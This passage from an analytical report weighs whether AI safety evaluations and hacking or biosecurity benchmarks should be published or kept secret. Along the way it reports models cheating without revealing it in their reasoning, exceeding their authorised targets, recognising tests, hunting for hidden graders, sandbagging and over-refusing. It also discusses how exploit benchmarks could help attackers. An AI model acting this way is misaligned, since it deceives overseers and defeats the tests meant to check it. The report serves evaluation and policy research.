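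Such a figure doesn't show how often awareness changed the model's behaviour, and it could miss awareness that the model never wrote down. The Decoder reports that in AISI's study of cheating, GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. Asking the model afterwards is unreliable too, since models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time.

Good test results are hard to interpret when a model may have recognised the test. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Astra may be better behaved, but it may also have trained on similar cases or recognised the scenario. OpenAI later revised the system card to clarify which of its alignment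 tests it had built after training. The revised card also says that the absence of observed failures does not prove the model is reliable in other settings.

Statistical tests can detect some forms of the behaviour. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every item, to one category of harm, or only to items with a trigger phrase. The researchers then looked for improbable patterns, such as failing easy items but passing hard ones. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 10% of normal models, the check caught 90% of the runs where the instruction covered one category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase.

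It caught only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout, because such a model looks like an ordinary but stricter one. Comparing each model with its own earlier results raised detection to at least 94% for all three kinds. But these models were following a simple instruction, so the experiment doesn't show that the checks would catch a model trained to evade them.

### Which routes secrecy would close

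Keeping a test secret helps against some of these routes and does nothing about others.

| Route | Who acts | Would secrecy close it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on leaked items | Developer | Yes, for as long as the items stay secret |
| Training on look-alike items | Developer | Partly, since a description of the test may be enough to write similar items |
| Reporting the best of many | Developer | No, since a secret test still returns a score for every variant |
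| Refusing too much | Developer | No, since a refusal scores well whatever the wording of the request |
| Exploiting the grader | Model | No, since the model can find loopholes during the test |
| Looking up answers | Model | Mostly, if no copy is within the model's reach |
| Recognising the test | Model | No, since an unfamiliar test can still look like a test |

A held-out set therefore helps mainly against leaks and lookups. Selective reporting needs a different remedy, such as a limit on the number of attempts or a duty to disclose them all. To catch over-refusal, a test needs a second score for harmless requests. Hidden checks can catch some grader exploits, such as code that works only for the values in the visible tests, but METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a model may search for the hidden checks too.

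Keeping a test secret can also make it harder for outsiders to detect the kinds of gaming that secrecy doesn't prevent. The statistical checks for sandbagging require the difficulty and discrimination of each item, which an outside auditor has only if someone shares them. Users of SWE-bench Verified found that models could read future fixes in a project's stored history. They could then assess the effect on the leaderboard because the benchmark's public repository held the transcripts.

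## What published tests give attackers

A published collection of attack prompts or hacking tasks may also help someone attack real targets, whether or not any model trains on it. How much it helps depends largely on which parts of the evaluation the attacker can get.

### What each part could offer

Attack prompts help attackers most directly, because a prompt that gets past one model's safeguards may also work on another's. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), which tests resistance to such prompts, treats the risk as especially serious for open-weight models. Anyone can download these models and run them privately, so the developer can't fix every copy. The benchmark's release policy depends on whether a publication "merely documents a weakness" or substantially reduces the effort, expertise or resources an attacker needs. Publishing the prompts usually helps attackers more than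 naming a broad type of attack.

Automated red-teaming software, such as PyRIT or garak, mainly saves labour. An attacker can run it against someone else's chatbot as easily as a tester can. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes testing a model's dangerous capabilities from drawing out more dangerous ones, and warns that methods for drawing them out could be sensitive to share.

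Much of the risk from hazardous question sets lies in the answer key. A question may hint at which problems matter, but the key supplies answers that experts have checked. The key adds little if those answers are in textbooks. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), however, covers practical laboratory skill. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that co-developed the test, describes this skill in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* as residing "in lab meetings and hallway conversations". Written answers to questions like these would be harder to find elsewhere.

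Each of ExploitGym's 898 hacking tasks supplies the source code of a vulnerable program, an input that triggers the flaw and a container to run it in. The flag the model must capture is a random string with no value outside the test, but the transcript of a successful run contains the attack itself. Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) warn in *ExploitGym* that skilled attackers could also finish attacks that a model only partly completed.

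Transcripts can even reveal flaws that nobody knew about. NYU's *AI agents are getting better at writing code* reports that models run on CyberGym, an earlier benchmark from Berkeley, found 17 new bugs. Fifteen were zero-days, flaws that attackers could use before a fix existed. The transcripts that outsiders most need for detecting cheating may therefore be the most dangerous to publish.

### Tests as training material

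Attackers can also use a set of graded tasks to train a model in the skill the tasks measure. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. A hacking evaluation already includes the tasks, the harness and the grader, so anyone able to retrain a model can use the scores to train it. The usual concern about training on a test is that it inflates the score, but the greater worry here is that the model may become better at hacking.

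Researchers already train models this way. *CTF Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used capture-the-flag challenges to train AI agents to find vulnerabilities. One packaged version of *CVE-Bench* has 80 tasks based on 40 critical flaws and detects successful attacks automatically. It is described as an evaluation, but reinforcement learning also needs an automatic signal of success.

The method works poorly when a model almost never succeeds, because there is little successful behaviour to reinforce. GLM-5.1 solved only four of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, so it would have learned little from most of them. *When the Model Cheats by Hacking the Exam* (Huang, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol was solving about a third by July 2026. The same public tasks may therefore become better training material as models improve.

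Some owners try to prevent this use. OpenCyberRange reviews each request for its hacking benchmark, PostExploitBench, by hand. Users must agree not to train models on the tasks, solutions or transcripts. A company with a reputation to protect may honour that promise, but a criminal would probably ignore it, so protection against criminals depends on the review.

### How to measure attacker uplift

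Attacker uplift is the difference between what attackers can do in two conditions: with a tool, and without it but with everything else they could already use. If success is the measure, then:

uplift = success rate with the tool − success rate without it

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, explain how to measure the uplift from an AI model. They recommend at least three conditions: people with ordinary resources such as web search, the AI working alone, and people working with the AI. The AI-alone condition shows whether people contribute anything or just pass on the model's output. The main measure is a ratio:

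U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without it

A U of 1 means the model made no difference.

The same design, with a different comparison, could measure how much an evaluation tool helps attackers. Both groups would have web search, published attack code and an AI model, but only one would have the tool. If the other group had no AI model, the measured effect would include the model's help as well as the tool's.

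Suppose 10% of people complete a simulated break-in without the tool and 15% complete it with the tool. The uplift is 5 percentage points, and U, the ratio of the two rates, is 1.5. Both figures are worth reporting, because a rise from 1% to 2% gives a higher ratio but an uplift of only 1 percentage point. If nobody succeeds without the tool and somebody does with it, U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as a sign of a new capability that needs the closest scrutiny.

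Small uplifts are expensive to detect. Vaccaro and colleagues want studies to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. If p₁ and p₂ are the success rates without and with the tool, and the test has the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly this many people:

n ≈ (1.96 + 1.645)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

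Detecting a rise from 10% to 50%, which matches Vaccaro and colleagues' example threshold of U = 5, takes about 30 people per group, while detecting a rise from 10% to 15% takes more than 1,100. They also collected public studies of AI models. Among the studies that compared separate groups and reported their size, no group had more than 25 participants or teams.

The law also limits what researchers can test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a study of AI assistance in weapons development could inadvertently violate national security laws or treaties. So researchers often substitute similar but harmless tasks, which may not predict performance on the dangerous ones. Hacking is easier to study because participants can attack a practice system.

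Nobody appears to have published a measurement of the uplift from an evaluation tool. Vaccaro and colleagues collected nine public results, all for AI models, and U was between 0.94 and 2.5 in the studies that gave a figure. ExploitGym is a partial substitute because its users can withhold each piece of information about a flaw and see how a model's success changes. That would show how much the information helps the model, but an attacker might be able to get the same information elsewhere.

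### What the makers of three tests released

Without measurements, the makers of hazardous tests have had to rely on judgement. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) published 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biological, chemical and computer security, along with their code. They removed sensitive and export-controlled information, and wrote questions about knowledge that leads up to, resembles or forms part of dangerous knowledge. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question.

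Li and colleagues argued that developers' private tests limited research into reducing misuse. They wanted a public benchmark for unlearning, which means removing selected knowledge from a trained model. After consulting biosecurity experts, they judged that the biology topics they included were unlikely to add much risk. But the benchmark's indirect questions make its results harder to interpret. A low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into useful help.

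The VCT, which SecureBio developed with the Center for AI Safety in 2025, comes closer to the skills that matter in a laboratory, but it leaves out explicitly hazardous material, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). That report gives results for the 107 of the VCT's 279 questions that don't require images. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, by the test's makers, reports that expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the test. The paper describes expert-level troubleshooting as useful for research but open to especially harmful misuse.

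Release decisions for other biology tests vary widely. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) publishes two paired examples and restricts access to the full set of 107 evaluations, citing accepted practice in biosecurity research. SecureBio's *BioTIER* (2026) releases 542 prompts to help developers block the most dangerous information without blocking ordinary biology. A test of refusals doesn't need correct answers, so releasing one can reveal less than releasing a quiz with its answer key.

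ExploitGym is the most open of the hacking examples. Its code is public under a licence that allows free reuse, and version 1.0 includes 869 of the 898 tasks, as Huang reports. Wang, Schiller and colleagues used only flaws from public sources that the software's maintainers had already fixed. If testing reveals a new flaw, they promise to withhold the details until a fix is available or 90 days have passed. They did not have a working attack for every task, because such attacks are hard to write. They consider the benchmark critical to discussions about safeguards, and argue that it helps defenders judge which flaws are serious.

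The rule about fixed flaws forbids the worst kind of release, which is attack code for flaws that are still unfixed. In June 2026 an anonymous researcher published such code for at least 15 software products without warning their makers. SC Media's *Anonymous researcher dumps zero-day exploits for multiple software products* (2026) reports that attackers were already exploiting at least two of the flaws.

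But a fix protects only those who install it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, reports that GLM 5.3 wrote working attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser for roughly $1,000 per attack. It worked from fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. The ExploitGym paper's claim that its data poses no immediate risk is therefore too strong for computers that still run old versions.

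### Testing the argument for withholding

The argument for keeping a tool closed has four premises:

- The tool adds to an attacker's ability.
- Attackers lack substitutes for it.
- Defenders can manage without it.
- Withholding it keeps it out of attackers' hands.

The evidence that published hacking tests make attackers more capable is mixed. ExploitGym's main results come from runs with standard defences switched off. When Wang, Schiller and colleagues switched them on, Claude Mythos Preview's successes fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. An attack that works in the test may therefore fail against a well-protected target. The model also matters at least as much as the tasks. With OpenAI's normal safety filters on, GPT-5.5 made no progress towards a working attack. The case that the tests help attackers is stronger if attackers can use the tasks to train an unrestricted model,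 because the skill could carry over to other targets.

Attackers have many substitutes for published hacking tasks. *Death By 20,000 PoCs* (Peterson, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck collected more than 20,000 public exploits and vulnerability analyses in 2025. VulnCheck sells such data, and its reviewers reject many supposed exploits because they contain no attack code, but the supply is still large. Lee's result suggests that an attacker can also start from a published fix. In biology, substitutes for practical know-how may be scarcer, although a public model that outscores most experts is a partial substitute.

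Defenders probably need the tools too, because the same tasks can measure defence. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents could exploit known flaws in real software and whether they could fix them. OpenAI's Codex CLI fixed 90% and exploited 32.5%, while Claude Code fixed 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. Finding out whether a model helps defenders more than attackers requires tasks of this kind.

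Withholding a tool works only if others can't easily rebuild it. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) recounts that two of ExploitGym's lead researchers, at Berkeley and the Max Planck Institute, were planning similar tests before they learned of each other's work. A group at Carnegie Mellon built ExploitBench, which, according to Epoch AI, uses 41 patched flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Secrecy is more promising for new material, so *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026) proposes controls on newly created pathogen data but not on existing data. A withheld test can still leak, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, but withholding it leaves the owner free to publish later, and publishing is hard to reverse.

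The argument is therefore weak for hacking tasks built from flaws that are already public and fixed, unless their use as training material turns out to matter a lot. It is much stronger for details of unfixed flaws and for new answer keys that contain hazardous biological know-how. A benchmark's owner can often withhold those and still publish the rest.

### Who loses when tests are closed

The main argument against secrecy is that it hurts defenders, small developers and academics most. Large developers can afford to write their own tests, but WMDP cost more than $200,000 to create, or about $50 per question. Running a free test can also be expensive. One pass through all of ExploitGym would cost about $31,000 at the average cost that Wang, Schiller and colleagues estimate for GPT-5.5. A small team that also had to build the tasks might do no testing at all.

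Keeping tests secret also stops some attackers, but mainly those who lack the money or skill to build a substitute. A well-funded state could probably make its own hacking benchmark, while a university group might not be able to. Secrecy might be worth the loss to small defenders if the main danger is a large number of unskilled attackers. If the main danger is a few capable attackers, secrecy mostly takes tools away from people who would have used them well.

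Restrictions on AI models can hinder defenders. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company tried to analyse its attack logs with a commercial AI model, but the model's safeguards blocked the requests, according to Huang. The company ran an open-weight model on its own computers instead. Willison argues that unequal access to models is making software harder to secure. Closed tests could create the same imbalance as restricted models if attackers can find substitutes and defenders can't.

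Withholding results can also leave the public and policymakers unaware of a risk. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) presents evidence that AI can help novices match or exceed experts, and argues that hiding it would impede governance and the design of safeguards. The paper gives combined results and omits operational detail. In *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly recommends publishing example tasks unless they would make dangerous information easier to find.

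Vetted access can reduce the loss for defenders, but it tends to favour people with recognised employers. OpenCyberRange, for instance, asks applicants to use an institutional or organisational email address, which an independent researcher may not have.

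## Publishing part of a test and withholding the rest

Besides vetting users, an owner can publish some parts of a test and keep the rest private. Many benchmarks already pair a free public set of questions with a restricted private one, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). How well this works depends on what the owner hides and who can still see it.

### Public design, private content

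In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues propose hybrid benchmarks, which keep their content private and make their design public. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching answers to the key and the method for combining results into a score. The design is an account of what the makers want to measure, with evidence that the scores measure it.

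One precedent is the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The College Board keeps live questions confidential but publishes the exam's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. Similarly, NIST tests every vendor's face recognition software on images the vendors haven't seen, then publishes detailed reports on the errors, including differences between demographic groups.

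Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards use private questions too, but reveal less about their design. Scale AI also supplies training data to clients, and Truong and colleagues warn that this data may resemble its private tests. An outsider who can see neither the data nor the tests would struggle to check this.

The proposal's weak point is that it keeps the grading rule private. Truong and colleagues do this because developers can optimise for a known rule, as they can for Chatbot Arena's public ranking formula. But about half of the major faults that Wang and colleagues' AI agent flagged in safety benchmarks were in the grading, and Qin and Tong reversed the ranking of two models by switching between documented grading rules. A safety test's owner could instead publish the grader's code and instructions and keep only the answers secret. That would make loopholes easier to find, but models already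 find them in graders hidden from them.

### What a held-out set can show

A held-out set stops developers from training on the test items, provided the items stay secret. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) sort contamination into five types and argue that holding items out prevents only this type.

A model may have trained on the documents behind the questions, such as the published case reports used to write a private genomics test. Hacking tests built from published flaws have the same weakness, because the model may have read about those flaws. The model's training data may also include the outcome of an event it is supposed to predict. The questions may be new but follow a familiar template, or the model may find the answers during the test. Angulo and colleagues also audited documents about AI evaluations and found none that addressed all five types,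 although their two coders often disagreed on how to apply the categories.

An owner with both public and private items can look for contamination by comparing the scores. Suppose a model gets 90% on 500 public items and 82% on 200 private ones. The gap is 8 points, and its standard error is:

√(0.90 × 0.10/500 + 0.82 × 0.18/200) ≈ 0.030, or 3 points

The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 14 points. If the two sets are equally hard, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time, so contamination of the public items is a likely explanation. A gap of 4 points could easily be noise.

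The calculation depends on the public and private sets being equally hard. The best way to ensure this is to write all the items first and then pick the private ones at random, as *Excess Separability* (2026) recommends. Writing a matching set later takes more work. If the split wasn't random, the owner can compare the sets' difficulty by testing models whose training ended before the benchmark came out. If those models also score about 8 points lower on the private items, the private items are probably just harder.

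Some public sets pass this check. *GIM* (2026) compared public and private scores for 47 model configurations and found a correlation of about 0.97, with no model doing conspicuously better on the public items. But a small gap can't rule out contamination that raises both scores, which could happen if the private items leaked or both sets came from the same documents.

### How private questions leak

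To test a model, an evaluator has to send it the questions, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can record them. Truong and colleagues see this as a major difference from the SAT, where a student is unlikely to memorise the exam. Recorded questions could end up in training data along with other customers' requests, even if the developer doesn't intend to cheat.

The record usually lacks the answer key, but the developer could ask experts or a stronger model to work out the answers. The questions alone are enough if the test measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. An evaluator that uses the developer's own model as the grader also sends the developer the answers, because a grading model usually needs the correct answer in its prompt.

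A contract can forbid the developer from keeping the questions, but the evaluator can't easily check whether the developer complies. Scale AI blocks models that may have seen its questions in earlier tests. Evaluators can run open-weight models on their own computers, so the developer doesn't receive the questions.

### Changing, delaying and marking the items

Rotating the items limits the damage from a leak. LiveBench publishes new questions every month, drawn from recent sources, according to *EnigmaForge* (2026). *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) points out that this protection is brief, because new items soon enter developers' training data once they are public. Rotation also makes scores harder to compare over time. If a model scores 80% in June and its successor scores 75% in December, the December questions may have been harder. Repeating some items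 in both months would help, but those items would be the most likely to leak.

EnigmaForge uses a program to generate new puzzles, each with a provably unique answer, so no particular puzzle has to stay secret. A developer could still train a model on thousands of similar puzzles. The approach also suits puzzles better than subjects such as laboratory biology, where experts have to write and check each question.

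With delayed release, the owner keeps items secret while they are in use and publishes them afterwards. Outsiders can then check the answer key and regrade old results. But they may find a serious fault only after the developer has released the model. The published items also can no longer serve as a held-out set. A delay gives software makers time to fix the flaws used in hacking tasks, but hazardous biology answers may be just as dangerous a year later.

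Owners can also add a marker string, often called a canary, a unique run of characters that should appear nowhere else. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a model reproduces the string, it has probably trained on the test. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) notes that a canary won't stop a developer who wants to train on the test. The search also misses copies of the test that omit the string. Several of the best-known benchmarks, including MMLU and MATH, don't have a canary, according to *Excess Separability*.

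*AgentFairBench* (2026) puts the same string in its public repository and on every private item. A model that reproduces it may have learned it from either source, and it is hard to prove that a developer never collected the public copy. A second string used only on the private items would give a clearer warning of a leak.

### Proving that nobody changed the test

If test items are secret, readers can't tell whether the owner swapped some of them after seeing the results. A cryptographic commitment, a kind of digital fingerprint, can prevent this. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) writes it as:

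com = Commit(m; ρ)

Here m is the file of test items, ρ is a random number and com is the fingerprint. The owner publishes com before the test and keeps m and ρ secret. When the owner later reveals both, anyone can recompute the fingerprint and check that it matches. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the file (the "hiding" property), and the owner can't feasibly find a different file that matches it (the "binding" property).

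The random number matters because some secrets are easy to guess. An answer key to ten multiple-choice questions with four options each has only 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible values. Without ρ, a computer could quickly fingerprint every possible key and find the one that matched.

*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) uses a commitment to stop forecasters from rewriting their predictions once they know the outcome. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a similar system for AI benchmarks. But a fingerprint doesn't show that the items are any good, or that the developer hadn't already seen them. An owner could also prepare several tests, publish a fingerprint for each and reveal only the one with the most convenient result, so readers need to know how many fingerprints the owner published. If the items are too dangerous ever to publish, only people with access to them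 can do the final check.

A developer can also make a commitment by publishing a fingerprint of its model before a test. It can then show later that customers are getting the version that passed. It should publish the fingerprint before it sees the questions, because otherwise it could train a model specifically for them.

### Sharing secrets with a few people, or with nobody

An owner can let selected outsiders read the private parts. *Charting the European LLM Benchmarking Landscape* (2025) distinguishes several levels of access, from fully public data to data that no outsider can see, with questions published without answers and data for researchers only in between. A biologist with access to a private answer key could find mistakes that a fingerprint wouldn't reveal. But each extra reader could leak the data, and the public has to trust the readers' conclusions. The owner could put a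 different marker string in each reader's copy to help trace a leak, though a careful leaker would remove it.

An evaluator and a developer can also run a test without seeing each other's secrets by using a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer in which the hardware encrypts data in memory. They first agree on the evaluation code. The evaluator then loads its questions and the developer loads its model, both encrypted. The enclave runs the code, releases the agreed results and issues a certificate that it ran only that code.

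*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes an early trial by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenMined, a nonprofit that makes privacy software. The evaluation took less than two hours once the material was in place. However, the trial used public stand-ins for the secret material, namely the old model GPT-2 and a set of biology questions.

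*Double Blind Evals* (2026), whose authors come from AVERI, Google, OpenMined and other organisations, reports a November 2026 pilot that tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark. Google couldn't see the prompts, and the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights (its internal parameters) or the code that ran it. This arrangement would stop prompts from leaking through a developer's logs.

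The parties still have to trust the hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that the cloud provider must protect the machines from physical attack. The pilot ran on Google's own cloud, so the evaluators relied on the company whose model they were testing. An independent host would be more convincing, if the developer agreed to it. Scale is another obstacle, because the largest models run on many chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) warns that a trusted result from one chip may not give an auditor enough information. An enclave also cannot show whether the hidden questions are fair.

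### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Keeping a test private can protect it from developers in general but still leave doubts about whoever has access to it. In November 2024, the research group Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult maths problems, most of which it kept private. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post by an Epoch AI contractor, most of the contributing mathematicians believed that only Epoch AI would run the benchmark and that nobody else would see the questions and answers.

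OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, from early 2025, says that OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 core problems and had access to the problems and solutions, apart from a planned holdout set. Epoch AI could test any company's model and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with others. It also needed permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement, and received that permission only shortly before OpenAI announced a record FrontierMath score for its o3 model.

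OpenAI said it hadn't used the data to guide the development of o3. No evidence has emerged that it did, but outsiders couldn't check. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. In the forum thread *bruce's Shortform*, bruce pointed out that Epoch AI's Tamay Besiroglu had already cited that set as a safeguard, although it was still unfinished.

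The holdout was to contain 50 problems. OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions, which it might have been able to work out. The set was also so small that it could reveal only severe contamination. If a model solves about half of all the problems, chance alone could produce a gap of up to 15 points between its scores on the 50 holdout problems and the other 250.

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly without being asked. Disclosure lets readers decide how much weight to give the score, though it doesn't remove a funder's advantage. FrontierMath tests mathematical ability, but a safety test with the same arrangement would raise the same doubt.

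### The unpublished White House framework

The US government has kept secret both a test and the rules for using it. An executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to develop a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack. It also told them to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to their most capable models for up to 30 days. The order did not classify the framework or require its publication.

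Officials finished the framework by their August deadline and went over it with selected companies on 4 August, but refused to publish it. A White House official argued that the government had no duty to publish material just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

Leaks have revealed some of the framework's contents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and excludes open ones. A source told Nolan that neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined (*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). Some in the industry fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Developers of open models can't tell from the outside whether they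 could apply.

The criticism has come from both left and right. On 9 September, 28 organisations, including Americans for Prosperity and the Center for American Progress, asked the president to publish the framework, including its standards, requirements, structure and operational details. They accepted that parts of it might need to stay secret. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, similarly told Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none to hide how the programme works.

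Mitchell reports two defences of the secrecy: national security and the fact that the framework is still changing. The government had to give formal reasons after Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for the records on 1 September under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). It said disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security", and cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information and the confidentiality of government deliberations and legal advice. It withheld messages naming the "trusted partners" who get early access to models because the names came from companies' confidential customer lists.

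These reasons are stronger for some of the material than for the rest. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that a detailed hacking benchmark could help attackers. Attackers could also use a list of trusted partners to choose targets. It is much harder to see how they would benefit from the definition of a covered model or the steps of a review. The national security claim also fits poorly with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified, although the government may have classified it since.

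Without the rules, outsiders can't tell whether a reviewed model faced a demanding test or a formality. A Semafor columnist suspects that the government doesn't yet have much of a method. Publishing the rules could settle that without revealing any test questions.

### How far Kerckhoffs's principle applies

Cryptographers have long had a rule that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist and cryptographer, argued for it in 1883. Designers who follow the rule can publish the method and let others look for weaknesses, and if the key leaks, they replace only the key.

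Applying the principle to an AI evaluation would mean publishing the harness, the grader and the scoring rule, and keeping only the items and answers secret. A test should still give a meaningful score when the developer and the model know how it works. ExploitGym failed this requirement once OpenAI's agents worked out how it generated its flags. Truong and colleagues quote the computer scientists Mark Braverman and Sumegha Garg, who warned that some information about a secret algorithm "is bound to leak over time".

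The comparison with cryptography is weaker for the test items. Two people can use a cryptographic key for years without showing it to an opponent, but an evaluator has to show each question to the model. Replacing a key takes almost no effort and the new one works as well as the old, while new test items take far more work to produce and may be harder or easier than the ones they replace. An attacker learns nothing about a randomly chosen key from the cipher's design, but a developer who knows a test's design may be able to write similar questions and train on them.

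Economists have also found reasons to hide part of a scoring rule. Truong and colleagues cite a model by Ederer, Holden and Meyer in which an employer announces two possible sets of weights and picks one at random. If an AI evaluator does the same, a developer that doesn't know whether harmful answers or needless refusals will count for more has a reason to reduce both. This can work better than any fully public rule if the developer dislikes risk and knows more than the evaluator about which task it finds easier. It can also satisfy Kerckhoffs's principle, because the evaluator can publish both sets of weights and keep only its choice secret. Publishing a fingerprint of that choice in advance would prove that the evaluator didn't change it after seeing the scores.

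### What to publish and whom to trust with the rest

The case for secrecy is usually strongest for items still in use and for hazardous answers, and weakest for the description of what the test measures.

| Part | Case for publishing | Case for withholding | Who could have access if it is private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and pass mark | Readers can judge whether the test supports the safety claim | Developers can write similar items and train on them | Rarely a reason to restrict it |
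| Tasks | Outsiders can find impossible or unrealistic tasks | Developers can train on them, and some help attackers | Vetted subject experts, or an enclave that nobody can read |
| Answer key | Outsiders can find wrong answers | Models can memorise it, and some answers are hazardous | At least two experts with no ties to the developer |
| Harness | Others can repeat the run and see whether the model had a fair chance | Attackers can reuse automated attack tools | The developer and an outside auditor |
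| Grader and scoring rule | Outsiders can find loopholes and recalculate scores | Developers can optimise for the rule | An outside auditor, with any random choice of weights revealed after the test |
| Transcripts | Outsiders can look for cheating and regrade answers | They reveal the tasks and may contain working attacks | An auditor who can read them in full, with edited extracts for the public |

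## Assurance vendors and their conflicts of interest

An outside auditor who sees the private parts of a test can help the public only if the auditor is free to report what those parts show. In late 2026, most organisations that do this work depend on AI developers for money, access to models, or both. They also sell very different services, so a developer's statement that outsiders have assessed its model can mean several things.

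### What the vendors sell

METR is a nonprofit that tests AI models, investigates incidents, and reviews developers' reports on the risks of their models. It runs mainly on donations. It takes no money from AI companies and turns down donations from employees of leading developers, but it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies. Even without fees from AI companies, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, according to its August 2026 announcement.

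Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals their developers don't want. Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, because it doubted that a nonprofit could meet the growing demand for its work. Venture investors are funding a new arm that builds software for monitoring AI agents, while philanthropy still funds some of the research. One of its three board members is independent of the company and its funders and is allowed to put the mission first.

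Apollo Research generally charges market rates. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out fees that depend on the result, and grants or investments from organisations that Apollo evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer may not work on that developer's evaluation.

Irregular and Gray Swan are venture-backed companies with AI developers as customers. Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, tests how well models can hack. It raised $80 million in a round led by Sequoia Capital and Redpoint Ventures, and reported millions of dollars in annual revenue (Irregular, 2025). Gray Swan attacks models to find ways around their safeguards. In *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, the company announced a $40 million round and said that 11 recent system cards (developers' safety reports on their models) cite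 its work (Link, 2026).

EquiStamp builds and runs evaluations for AI safety labs. Its *Research Operations for AI Safety* says the company's status as a public benefit corporation requires it to put alignment ahead of profit. That legal status usually requires less. In Delaware, where many such companies register, directors must balance the public benefit against shareholders' interests.

Other vendors sell software that customers run themselves, such as Promptfoo, the testing tool that OpenAI agreed to buy.

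Established audit firms such as Schellman and A-LIGN mostly examine companies, not models. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant gives an opinion on a supplier's general controls, such as those that protect customers' data. A certificate under ISO 42001, an international standard, covers how a company manages its AI. A company could pass both while its model remained easy to misuse.

The newest product links certificates to insurance. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) created AIUC-1, a standard for the security, safety and reliability of AI agents. It offers certification, auditing and insurance, according to Schellman, the first firm to audit against the standard. In October 2026 AIUC joined with the AICPA, the American accountants' body that governs SOC 2. Their joint offering combines the two schemes (The Professions Cloud, *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)*,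 2026). According to Bramwell's *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (2026), the partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents, a description in which they have an obvious interest.

### How far the services differ

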